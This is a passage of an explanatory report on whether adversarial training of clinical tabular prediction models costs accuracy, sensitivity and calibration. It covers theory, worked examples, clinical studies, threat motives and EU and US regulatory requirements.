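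The limit holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not help. The training objective does matter. Tsipras and colleagues showed that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a linear support vector machine with standard training has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

The construction relies on having many weak features, which a small table may lack. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03 and the attacker needs a budget of 0.06. With 30, η is 0.55 and the budget is 1.1. The strong feature's two values are 2 apart, so a budget above 1 is enough to flip it too, and no robust alternative remains. The full version of the construction therefore needs more than 36 weak features.

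A milder version does fit. With 30 weak features and η = 0.4, their average is right 98.6% of the time, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.8 standard deviations in every column, which is not a small change. On a table of this size, conflict between robustness and accuracy seems more likely to come from one precise predictor with too large a budget, like B above, than from many weak ones.

### The reply: well-separated classes allow both

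Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in realistic image tasks. They call data r-separated if any two cases from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, an accurate and robust classifier always exists.

Suppose a classifier assigns each row to the class whose nearest possible member is closer. An unaltered ill patient is at distance 0 from the ill class and at least 2r from the healthy one. After a change smaller than r, the patient is less than r from the ill class and more than r from the healthy one, so the prediction stays the same. The classifier's clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%.

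Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in real image sets, using the infinity norm. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. For handwritten digits, the gap was 0.737 and the budget 0.1. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves with endless tails, so the two results are compatible.

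Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample can't prove separation in the whole population. This gap is serious for clinical tables but modest for images, because people rarely confuse a truck with a frog.

### Testing separation on clinical tables

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured the same property on 13 tabular datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. They first removed the fewest rows needed to eliminate pairs with almost identical features but different labels. The last column gives the highest test accuracy among the four kinds of model they trained, all of them trees or point scores.

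| Data | Rows | Features | Rows removed | Closest pair from different classes | Best accuracy on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 0% | 0.11 | 96% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0% | 0.11 | 76% |
| Heart disease | 270 | 20 | 0% | 0.13 | 82% |
| Mammography | 961 | 14 | 17% | 0.33 | 79% |

By this measure, the diabetes data are perfectly separated. A classifier could label all 768 rows correctly and withstand any change of up to 0.055 of each feature's range. Yet the best model misclassified almost one in four new patients, so the classes effectively overlap for these models.

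The sample looks separated because 768 rows fill an eight-dimensional box very thinly. If someone scattered 500 rows of one class and 268 of the other evenly at random over such a box, the closest opposite pair would typically be about 0.12 apart. The measured 0.11 is therefore no evidence of separation, since meaningless labels could produce a similar figure. (Real rows cluster, so the comparison is rough.)

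The breast cancer figure has a different explanation. The table's size suggests that it is the older Wisconsin data, whose features are whole-number grades from 1 to 10, so one grade is a ninth of the range, or 0.11. The measured gap therefore means only that no benign row is identical to a malignant one. In the mammography data, where 13 of the 14 features are yes/no, some benign and malignant rows are identical.

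A better test of separation is how well any model predicts new patients. High test accuracy doesn't prove that the classes are separated, but a persistent error rate of 20% strongly suggests that they aren't, or that the separation can't be learned from the available rows.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also trained a robust point score, and the amount of accuracy lost differed sharply between tables. On the heart data, the robust score matched the best ordinary score's 82% accuracy, and the average change needed to flip a correct prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.32 of the range. On the diabetes data, that change rose from 0.09 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 76% to 65%. This was no more accurate than always predicting the larger class, which contains 65% of the rows.

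### Why robustness takes more data

Even when a robust rule exists, finding it can take more training rows than finding an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains this with two separated clouds of points in a plane. Any line between the clouds is perfectly accurate, but if the attacker can move a point by half the gap between them, only one line is also perfectly robust. Finding that line requires training rows near the edges of both clouds, and those may be rare.

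Useless features cause a related problem. Suppose only one of 30 standardised features is informative, with class means at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A simple learning method weights each feature by the average of its value times the label. The 29 useless features should get a weight of zero, but with 400 rows each gets a random weight of about ±0.05. In clean data these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can change the features so that the errors add up.

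| Training rows | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| 1,600 | 83.9% | 72.6% |
| 40,000 | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Unlimited | 84.1% | 77.3% |

At 400 rows, clean accuracy is within a point of its limit, but robust accuracy is still 10 points below its own limit. A hospital that measured only clean accuracy would conclude that it had enough patients, when it had too few for robustness.

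Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed the same learning method on data with d features, all informative but noisy. They set the noise so that a single training row is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy requires a number of training rows proportional to ε²√d, once ε is large enough to matter. They also proved that every method needs at least that many, up to a constant and a factor of log d.

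The √d factor suggests that robustness requires less extra data for small tables, since going from 3,072 features to 30 cuts the factor from 55 to 5.5. But the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many patients to recruit. It also assumes normally distributed features. For yes/no features, Schmidt and colleagues found that the extra data requirement disappears if the model first rounds each value back to yes or no, though linear models without this step still need many more rows.

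When training data is scarce, adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. In the 30-column example, it would ideally remove the 29 random weights, which would raise both clean and robust accuracy to their limits. Tsipras and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. So a small gain in clean accuracy after adversarial training may mean that the original model was overfitted rather than that robustness has no effect on accuracy.

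Unlabelled rows may also help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra rows and a second model trains robustly on both the original and the newly labelled rows. This provably eliminates the trade-off for linear regression without noise. Hospitals often have many records without a confirmed diagnosis, but clinical labels are noisy, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

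### Losses that come from training

Yang and colleagues had shown that robust and accurate classifiers of their images should exist, so they investigated why training failed to find them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was 99.8% accurate on clean training images and 83.5% on new ones, where an ordinary network scored 93.8%. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on new ones, so much of the robustness it had learned did not carry over to new images.

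They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network also improved, from 95.9% to 96.7%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6. If the data had made the original gap unavoidable, no change in training could have improved both of the TRADES network's accuracies. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

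Ordinary training can also produce an accurate but fragile classifier when robust ones exist. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites a proof of this for gradient-based training of two-layer ReLU networks, which are about the simplest neural networks. It also cites work on one mechanism, in which the network averages several predictive directions into a single fragile one.

On tabular data, the clearest sign of a training failure is a large difference between networks trained on the same rows. In the credit benchmark, adversarial training with the same data and budget lowered one design's overall accuracy by 1.3 points and made another approve every loan.

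### What remains with unlimited data

The statisticians Zhang, Peng and Yang (not the team behind TRADES) separate the avoidable and unavoidable parts using minimax rates, which describe how the best possible method's worst-case error over a broad class of problems shrinks. They measure error as the robust error minus the lowest ordinary error achievable with perfect knowledge. This excess has two terms.

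The statistical term comes from the limited number of rows, n, and shrinks as n grows. The geometric term comes from patients near the decision boundary. It depends on the attack radius r, a Euclidean distance, and does not change with n.

Both depend on how smoothly the true risk varies with each feature. A smoothness of 1 means that the risk changes at most in proportion to the feature. At 0.5 it can change as fast as the square root, so a step of 0.01 could shift the risk by as much as 0.1, times some constant. Write b for the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, s for the smallest of them, and d for the number of features. A further number, α, is larger when fewer patients have a true risk near 50%. Up to constants, the terms are

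statistical: n^(−b(1+α)/(2b+d)), geometric: r^(s(1+α)/(s+1)).

The second formula holds when αs is below 1. When αs is above 1, the geometric term is simply proportional to r.

Only the least smooth feature appears in the geometric term. Suppose the true risk is above 50% except in a narrow window of one feature, where it dips below. A classifier that ignores the dip misclassifies patients inside the window. If it follows the dip, an attacker can flip its predictions for patients on either side of the window's edges. The rougher the relation between feature and risk, the deeper a narrow dip can be, and the more accuracy the classifier loses by ignoring it. One rough feature is enough to create this tradeoff, even if the others are smooth.

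For example, suppose two features have smoothness 0.5 and 2, and α = 1. The harmonic mean of the smoothness values is 0.8, so four times as many rows would cut the statistical term to 54% of its size. Halving the attack radius would cut the geometric term to 63%. If the second feature were much smoother, four times as many rows would cut the statistical term to almost half, but the geometric term would be unchanged.

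### The trade-off curve

Zhang and colleagues then asked how robust a method can be if its extra ordinary error must stay within a fixed allowance. They answered this for risks with a least smoothness of at most 1 and αs below 1. The curve has a flat part, a falling part and another flat part. With one feature, a smoothness of 1, α = 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Allowed extra ordinary error | Extra robust error due to the attack |
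|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.10 |
| 0.003 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

The formulas omit constants, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. A very strict allowance forces the classifier to follow every dip. A looser one lets it ignore the narrower dips, which removes vulnerable edges. Beyond some point, ignoring more dips would add as much error as it removes.

Small datasets may never show this trade-off. In the same setting, the statistical term is about 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 patients. That is more than the largest allowance in the table, so a shortage of data would hide the trade-off at this radius. Reducing the term to the allowance in the top row would take about a million patients.

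The conflict is also mild in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the attack radius shrinks as 1/√n, with n the number of rows. Requiring the best convergence rate for ordinary error multiplies the excess robust error by n^(1/24). Ignoring constants, that is 1.3 for 400 rows and 1.8 for a million. The trade-off is mathematically real, but a badly trained network or a carelessly chosen attack budget could easily increase error more.

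### Five methods on the Wisconsin data

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, ALPHA, on the diagnostic Wisconsin table, using three of its 30 features: mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness. ALPHA divides the feature space into boxes and fits a simple curve to the risk in each. It sets the box size based on error on attacked validation rows, and takes a majority vote over 11 random splits.

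They compared it with two nearest-neighbour methods and two neural networks. AP-kNN removes training rows that lie too close to the other class before looking up neighbours. Robust 1-NN is a modified rule using a single neighbour. One network used adversarial training with PGD and the other used TRADES.

Each of 100 random splits used 80% of the patients for training and 20% for testing. The program replaced every value with its rank among the training patients, scaled from 0 to 1. All five methods were trained for an attack radius of 0.08 and tested against the same attacks at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. The table gives the test error averaged over all 17 radii.

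| Method | Mean test error | Standard error over the splits |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% | 0.17 |
| PGD adversarial training | 6.79% | 0.18 |
| TRADES | 7.01% | 0.19 |
| AP-kNN | 8.92% | 0.22 |
| Robust 1-NN | 9.61% | 0.24 |

ALPHA was about level with the two networks at small radii and better at larger ones. Its average lead over PGD training is 0.44 percentage points, or half a patient in a test set of 114. The standard errors make this lead look more certain than it is, because all 100 splits reuse the same 569 patients. The gap of roughly two points or more between the networks and the nearest-neighbour methods is more convincing.

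The experiment ranks defences but doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose, because its averages mix clean and attacked errors and it has no undefended model for comparison. A simulation in the same paper, with 400 rows and one feature, comes closer to measuring this loss. Zhang and colleagues chose the box size by either attacked or ordinary validation error. Choosing by attacked error gave a robustness advantage that grew with the radius, while ordinary error rose only modestly.

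Ranking the values gives every column the same spread, which avoids the problem with feature B. But equal steps in rank are unequal steps in the original measurement. For a normally distributed feature, moving from the 50th to the 58th percentile is a change of 0.2 standard deviations, while moving from the 90th to the 98th is a change of almost 0.8. The attack can therefore change extreme values the most, and the sickest patients often have extreme values.

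### Finding the cause on a real table

A developer whose defended network has lost accuracy can check the causes in order of how easy they are to test, starting with the budget, ε. For each important feature, the developer can compare ε with half the distance between the two class means. If ε is larger, as it was for B, robust training will tend to discard that feature, and a clinician should decide whether a change of that size is a plausible error or describes a different patient.

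If robust logistic regression beats the defended network on both clean and robust accuracy at the same budget, something went wrong in the network's training. Logistic regression is useful for this check because any minimum its robust training reaches is a global minimum.

To test for a shortage of data, the developer can retrain both the defended and the undefended network on half the rows, several times. If the defence causes a clearly larger drop in accuracy with half the rows, data from more patients would probably reduce the drop. A wide gap between accuracy under attack on training rows and on new rows also suggests a shortage of data. If the drop hardly changes with the number of rows and several well-trained models show it, the most likely explanation is that the most informative measurements are also the easiest to disturb. More precise measurements would then help more than another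 defence.

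## Do defended models stay reliable enough for clinical use?

If only one patient in ten is ill, a defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points can make a model miss three-quarters of the ill patients it used to find. Whether a defended model suits a hospital depends on figures that robustness studies rarely report, and on how likely anyone is to alter the inputs.

### What a hospital needs besides accuracy

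A hospital usually sets a model's specificity, for example at 90%, according to how many false alarms its staff can handle, then measures what share of ill patients the model finds. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* compares two models that flag hospital patients for conversations about their future care. They were right about a similar share of the patients they flagged (80% and 76%), but one found 69% of the patients it should have and the other only 20%. Part of the gap comes from their cutoffs, which gave them specificities of 87% and 95%, so a fair comparison would hold specificity fixed.

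Calibration matters wherever staff act on the predicted risk itself. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* tested undefended models on two hospital datasets. On one of them, TabPFN scored 0.134 and TabNet 0.249. Predicting 50% for everybody scores 0.25, so TabNet was barely better than that even without a defense. Many developers never check calibration. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of models for a life-threatening tear in the main artery, found only one deep-learning study that assessed it. The review recommends cutoffs that keep sensitivity at 99% or more, because a missed case can be fatal.

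Net benefit combines the two kinds of error according to the risk at which the hospital acts. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds t, the net benefit is

(ill patients found)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. Acting at 20% implies that finding one ill patient is worth four false alarms, so each false alarm counts as a quarter.

A hospital needs these figures for each group of patients it treats, although estimates for small groups are imprecise. The figures also have to hold after retraining, because networks that differ only in their random seed may predict different risks for the same patient.

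### How a defence can lose the ill patients

Suppose one feature averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and 10% of patients are ill. The model flags everyone above a cutoff. An attacker can move the feature by up to ε = 0.5 in either direction.

| Cutoff | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity under attack |
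|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (fewest clean errors) | 93.0% | 46% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 27% |
| 2.20 (fewest errors under attack) | 91.1% | 12% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 4% |
| 0 (midpoint between the classes) | 84.1% | 84% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69% |

At the cutoff with the highest robust accuracy, the model detects 12% of ill patients, or 4% under attack. Its robust accuracy there is only 0.1 percentage points above the 90.0% from labelling every patient healthy.

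The cutoff rises because healthy patients outnumber ill ones. With the cutoff at 1.10, an attack can push a healthy patient at 0.60 above it and an ill patient at 1.60 below it. There are three times as many healthy patients at 0.60 as ill patients at 1.60, so raising the cutoff slightly protects three healthy patients for each ill patient it exposes. Raising it further continues to protect more patients than it exposes until the cutoff reaches 2.20.

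Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best robust classifier for normally distributed classes with equal spread. In this example, their formula puts the cutoff at

ln(healthy share/ill share) / (2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.25 the cutoff is 1.46 and sensitivity is 32%. At ε = 0.75 the cutoff is 4.39, which almost nobody exceeds. The same cutoff is best with or without an attacker when the classes are equally common, because the logarithm is then zero. Dobriban and colleagues proved that if one class is more common, no classifier minimises both the clean error and the robust error, however much data it learns from.

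The hospital can restore sensitivity by lowering the cutoff, but this reduces robust accuracy. Moving the cutoff back to 1.10 restores the 46% sensitivity and lowers robust accuracy from 90.1% to 87.8%. Moving it to 0 raises sensitivity to 84% and lowers robust accuracy to 69.1%. The lost accuracy comes entirely from false alarms, since a lower cutoff also finds more ill patients under attack. If the hospital considers one missed illness as bad as nine false alarms, the two classes have equal total weight. The midpoint is then the best cutoff with and without an attack, and the conflict disappears. Much of the damage in this example therefore comes from using plain accuracy, which counts every error equally.

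A new cutoff can't help if the defence has also changed how the model ranks patients, as it may in a model with many features. Comparing sensitivity at the same specificity separates a change in ranking from a shift that a new cutoff could correct. On real data, that shift can go in either direction. On the intensive-care data, adversarial training made one network flag fewer patients and another flag almost everyone.

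Models with more than two classes can change more abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three groups, centred on a low, a middle and a high value, that make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the population. The most accurate classifier uses all three labels, but a more robust one never uses the middle label. They also found that a small change in the problem can make the best robust classifier switch abruptly to a different form. A triage model with low, intermediate and high risk categories could lose the intermediate one in this way.

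Image experiments agree with the two-class theory. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were rare. Adversarial training widened the performance gap between common and rare classes, and robust accuracy on the rare ones was very low. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves a similar result for a linear model and proposes giving each class its own perturbation budget as a remedy.

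Separate budgets for ill and healthy rows make sense in medicine, because people who hide an illness and people who feign one shift their measurements in opposite directions. Training the one-feature model only against hidden illness, where ill rows can move by 0.5 and healthy rows cannot move, gives a cutoff of 1.21 and a sensitivity of 41%. Training it only against feigned illness gives a cutoff of 1.71 and a sensitivity of 24%. A developer who knows which direction the attacker wants to push can keep most of the sensitivity.

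### What happens to the predicted risks

Adversarial training also changes the predicted risks, and for logistic regression on this one feature we can calculate the change exactly. The worst attack always lowers an ill patient's value by 0.5 and raises a healthy patient's by 0.5. Training therefore fits the model to classes centred on +0.5 and −0.5, which are closer together than the real ones. With unlimited data, the fitted score is x − 2.2, whereas the score that gives true risks is 2x − 2.2.

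| Feature value | True risk | Defended model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 23% |
| 2 | 86% | 45% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |

The defended model is underconfident, meaning its predicted risks are not extreme enough. They average 8%, although 10% of patients are ill. If the hospital acts at a predicted risk of 20%, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows (net benefit uses unrounded counts).

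| Model | Ill patients found, of 100 | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 72 | 72 | 54 |
| Defended, no attack | 57 | 32 | 50 |
| Undefended, every patient attacked | 54 | 164 | 13 |
| Defended, every patient attacked | 38 | 85 | 16 |

The defence lowers net benefit by about five units when there is no attack and raises it by about four when there is one. It therefore increases net benefit overall only if attackers alter more than 56% of all rows.

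A hospital can correct underconfidence by recalibrating, which means fitting a new intercept and slope to the scores of its own patients. In the one-feature model, doubling the slope restores the true risks, but it also restores the undefended model and its weaknesses, because the defence consisted only of shrinking the slope. With more features, the defence also changes their relative weights, which recalibration does not change, so some protection can remain. Developers should therefore measure robustness on the recalibrated model, at the cutoff the hospital will use.

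Adversarially trained image networks also tend to be less confident in their predictions. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares 71 of them with ordinary counterparts and finds that the ordinary networks were overconfident when they were wrong. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines 15 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and eight for larger photographs, and concludes that such models tend to be underconfident. Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on how overconfident the network was to begin with.

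Models trained on few patients usually start out overconfident. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) preregistered the analysis plan and simulated patients whose true risks were known. The reference method was a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. With 200 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, its median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75. A slope of 1 is ideal, and lower values mean the predicted risks are too extreme. A mild defence might cancel part of this error, but Ebrahim tested no defended models, so this is a guess.

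The same simulation shows that good calibration can require more than 3,000 patients. Ebrahim required the average predicted risk to be within one percentage point of the truth, and the calibration intercept and slope to be within 0.1 of their ideal values, with a stricter limit on the average for rare outcomes. With 3,000 patients, logistic regression and the two better foundation models met this standard in only 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome occurred in 10% or 30% of patients, and in 35% to 50% when it occurred in 3%. Some clinical studies train small networks on a few hundred patients.

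Recalibration also needs data. For TabPFN trained on 500 simulated patients, recalibrating on 100 local ones raised the average gap between predicted and true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 local patients left the gap about the same or slightly smaller. It helped most where the original model was poor, and it made good models trained on 3,000 patients slightly worse.

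A certificate for the predicted class does little to protect the predicted risk. With a cutoff of 50%, an attack could raise a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 45% without breaking the certificate, although a doctor would respond very differently to those two risks. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) proposed a bound on calibration error under attack. They group predictions by confidence, then add up the error measured on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and an estimate of how far an attack could move the confidence.

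On eight medical image datasets, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups with one family of networks. With another network, it held for as few as 23% of groups when the test images differed from those used to compute the bound. The estimate of how far confidence can move assumes that confidence changes linearly, so the bound is not a strict guarantee.

### What clinical studies have measured

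There is little evidence on clinical tables, partly because "adversarial training" in medicine often means debiasing instead. In debiasing, a second network is trained to predict a patient's ethnicity or another attribute from the first network's internal values, while the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. This method addresses fairness between groups and does not alter the inputs.

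*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* uses adversarial training to reduce differences between ethnic groups in a COVID-19 model, with the cutoff set for a sensitivity of 90%. The standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups fell from 3.9 to 2.2 percentage points in one group of patients, but by only 0.1 percentage points in three others. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, used a similar technique to reduce differences between blood-pressure groups in a dialysis model tested on 14 patients.

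*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (2026), by Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, claims "adversarially robust" prediction of Parkinson's disease from the records of 1,084 people. The study tests decision trees and random forests against two attacks on the training data. One flips 5% of the labels, and the other adds a column that reveals a sensitive attribute such as race. The study includes no defence against altered patient values. Its neural network has an "adversarial robustness" version, but the term here refers to debiasing. Debiasing for race lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9% and narrowed the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions from 9.4 to 3.5 points.

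Those figures are useful evidence about fairness, though some of the tree results are inconsistent. Several tables list a recall of about 70% and a true positive rate of about 5% for the same model. Both terms mean sensitivity, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full clinical evaluation. It tested 17 models, including small neural networks, on 4,068 responses to a ten-item autism questionnaire, and measured accuracy, calibration and robustness separately for children, adolescents and adults. Models that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. AdaBoost, an ensemble of simple trees, classified every adult in the test set correctly, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points. TabPFN was the best model at ranking children by likelihood of autism, but the least robust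 in that age group. A small network with default settings lost almost no accuracy under random noise in any age group, and its calibration error was between 3 and 8 points. After tuning, its calibration error among adolescents rose from 8 to 15 points.

None of the models had a defence. The tests used random flips, random noise and deletion of the most important answers, not an optimised attack. The noise turns a yes/no answer into a value such as 0.8, which no respondent can give. The flips are also a problem because they can change the correct label. The labels come from the questionnaire, on which six or more points suggest autistic traits, so if someone has exactly six points and one answer is flipped, a model that changes its prediction may be right.

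The subgroup results that a hospital would want are missing here too. Singh and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups because some were too small. (Black respondents made up 4.1% of the records.)

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes an audit that combines four measures into a score out of 100. Robustness to FGSM counts for 35%, resistance to membership inference for 25%, and calibration and distance to the decision boundary for 20% each. Membership inference is an attack that tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. A model that scores 80 or more counts as ready for use.

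| Data and model | FGSM score | Calibration score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.622 | 56.8 |
| Wisconsin, adversarially trained XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.544 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.000 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, adversarially trained XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.446 | 77.7 |

The defended models are boosted trees, so their scores are not direct evidence about neural networks. The perfect FGSM scores also may not reflect real robustness. The attack was built against a logistic regression and then transferred to the trees, and Eniolade acknowledges that it may have been ineffective against them.

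The total also has a flaw that matters for any similar audit, because none of its four measures rewards finding ill patients. A model that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the share of patients who are ill, would score close to 100. Like the collapsed networks in the credit benchmark, it would be perfectly robust but useless. It would also reveal nothing about who was in the training data, and its average predicted risk would be correct.

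### Who would alter a patient's numbers?

Authors most often cite money as the motive for attacks. Eniolade, citing a 2019 paper by Finlayson and colleagues on attacks against medical machine learning, gives the example of a model that approves a fraudulent insurance claim because it scores the risk too low. A patient might also exaggerate symptoms to get a drug or a benefit, or hide them to keep a driving licence. These people can rarely alter laboratory values, but they don't need to keep their changes small.

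Connected devices give attackers a more dangerous way in. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an attack on a system that predicts blood glucose and recommends insulin doses. A glucose meter sends its readings to a phone app over Bluetooth, the app passes them to a model on a server, and the recommendation may go straight to an insulin pump. By exploiting a known weakness in the Bluetooth link, an attacker could insert false readings without touching the model or the pump. A false high reading could lead to an insulin overdose.

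The commercial app's model is secret, so the demonstration used a published prediction method. Elnawawy and colleagues also reviewed 20 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found published attacks on most of the types of algorithm the devices use. They note that this doesn't prove that any particular device is vulnerable.

Adversarial training would be a weak defense against the glucose attack. Someone who controls the link between the meter and the app can replace a reading of 100 mg/dL with 250, since the false readings only have to look physiologically plausible. That change is far larger than any a glucose model could be trained to withstand and still be useful. Authenticating the messages sent over the link would stop this attack at any size without reducing the model's accuracy.

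Research on robustness in healthcare covers ordinary data problems more often than adversarial attacks. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. Of these, 82 used clinical data such as patient records. Adversarial attacks accounted for 22% of the combinations based on images and 7% of those based on signals such as heart tracings. For clinical data, the emphasis was on missing values, which accounted for 20% of combinations. Across all data types, the most common topic was accidental changes to the input, with 142 combinations, and the least common was unequal class sizes, with 15.

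This distribution probably reflects convenience as well as risk, since attack methods come from image research. Still, the priority given to missing data on clinical tables seems right. When a laboratory value is missing, software often fills in the average. If the patient's true value is three standard deviations above average, the resulting change is six times the budget of 0.5 in the example.

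A defence against small worst-case changes may not help with everyday problems, as the one-feature model shows.

| Situation | Accuracy, undefended cutoff (1.10) | Accuracy, defended cutoff (2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Random measurement error, standard deviation 0.5 | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 30% of patients ill instead of 10% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Worst-case change of 0.5 for every patient | 87.8% | 90.1% |

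Random error mostly cancels out over many patients, so the undefended cutoff remains better. If illness becomes more common, the defended cutoff does much worse, because it already misses most ill patients. On real clinical data, Ebrahim found that no model withstood a change in how often the outcome occurred. Recalibrating on 500 local patients reversed most of the damage.

The case for adversarial training is weak for most hospital models that use laboratory values and vital signs. It is stronger where the person who supplies the numbers gains from a particular prediction, or where readings travel over a network that the hospital doesn't control. Even in those cases, hospitals should put range checks and secure connections in place first.

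### What EU and US rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in its intended use. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets further requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be resilient to errors and faults. Developers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act names explicitly.

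The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind manufacturers at the end of 2026.

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new submissions for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It requires manufacturers to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and to maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which is not binding, lists altered inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider.

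None of these texts specifies a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy. Manufacturers can therefore meet them with very different evidence, so the hospital has to ask for these details.

### What to request before accepting a defended model

Besides the basic robustness report that any tabular network needs, a hospital should ask the supplier for:

- a description of who might alter the inputs, which values they could change and in which direction;
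- an explanation of what "adversarial training" means in the product, since it may refer to debiasing;
- sensitivity at the hospital's chosen specificity, with and without an attack, for the defended and undefended models;
- the calibration intercept and slope on local patients, and robustness measured again after any recalibration;
- the net benefit at the risk at which staff will act, and the share of altered rows above which the defence does more good than harm;
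- the same results for each important group of patients, with the number of ill patients in each group;
- tests with missing values, realistic measurement error, and patients from a later period or another hospital;
- how much an individual patient's risk varies over at least ten retrained models;
- the security measures that protect the data before they reach the model.

The hospital can check some of this itself by running the model without showing staff the predictions, then comparing them with patients' outcomes. Five hundred patients may be enough to recalibrate the model but not to measure its sensitivity precisely. If 10% of them are ill, a sensitivity of 80% would be based on 50 people and have a confidence interval from 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way takes around 250 ill patients, or 2,500 patients in all.
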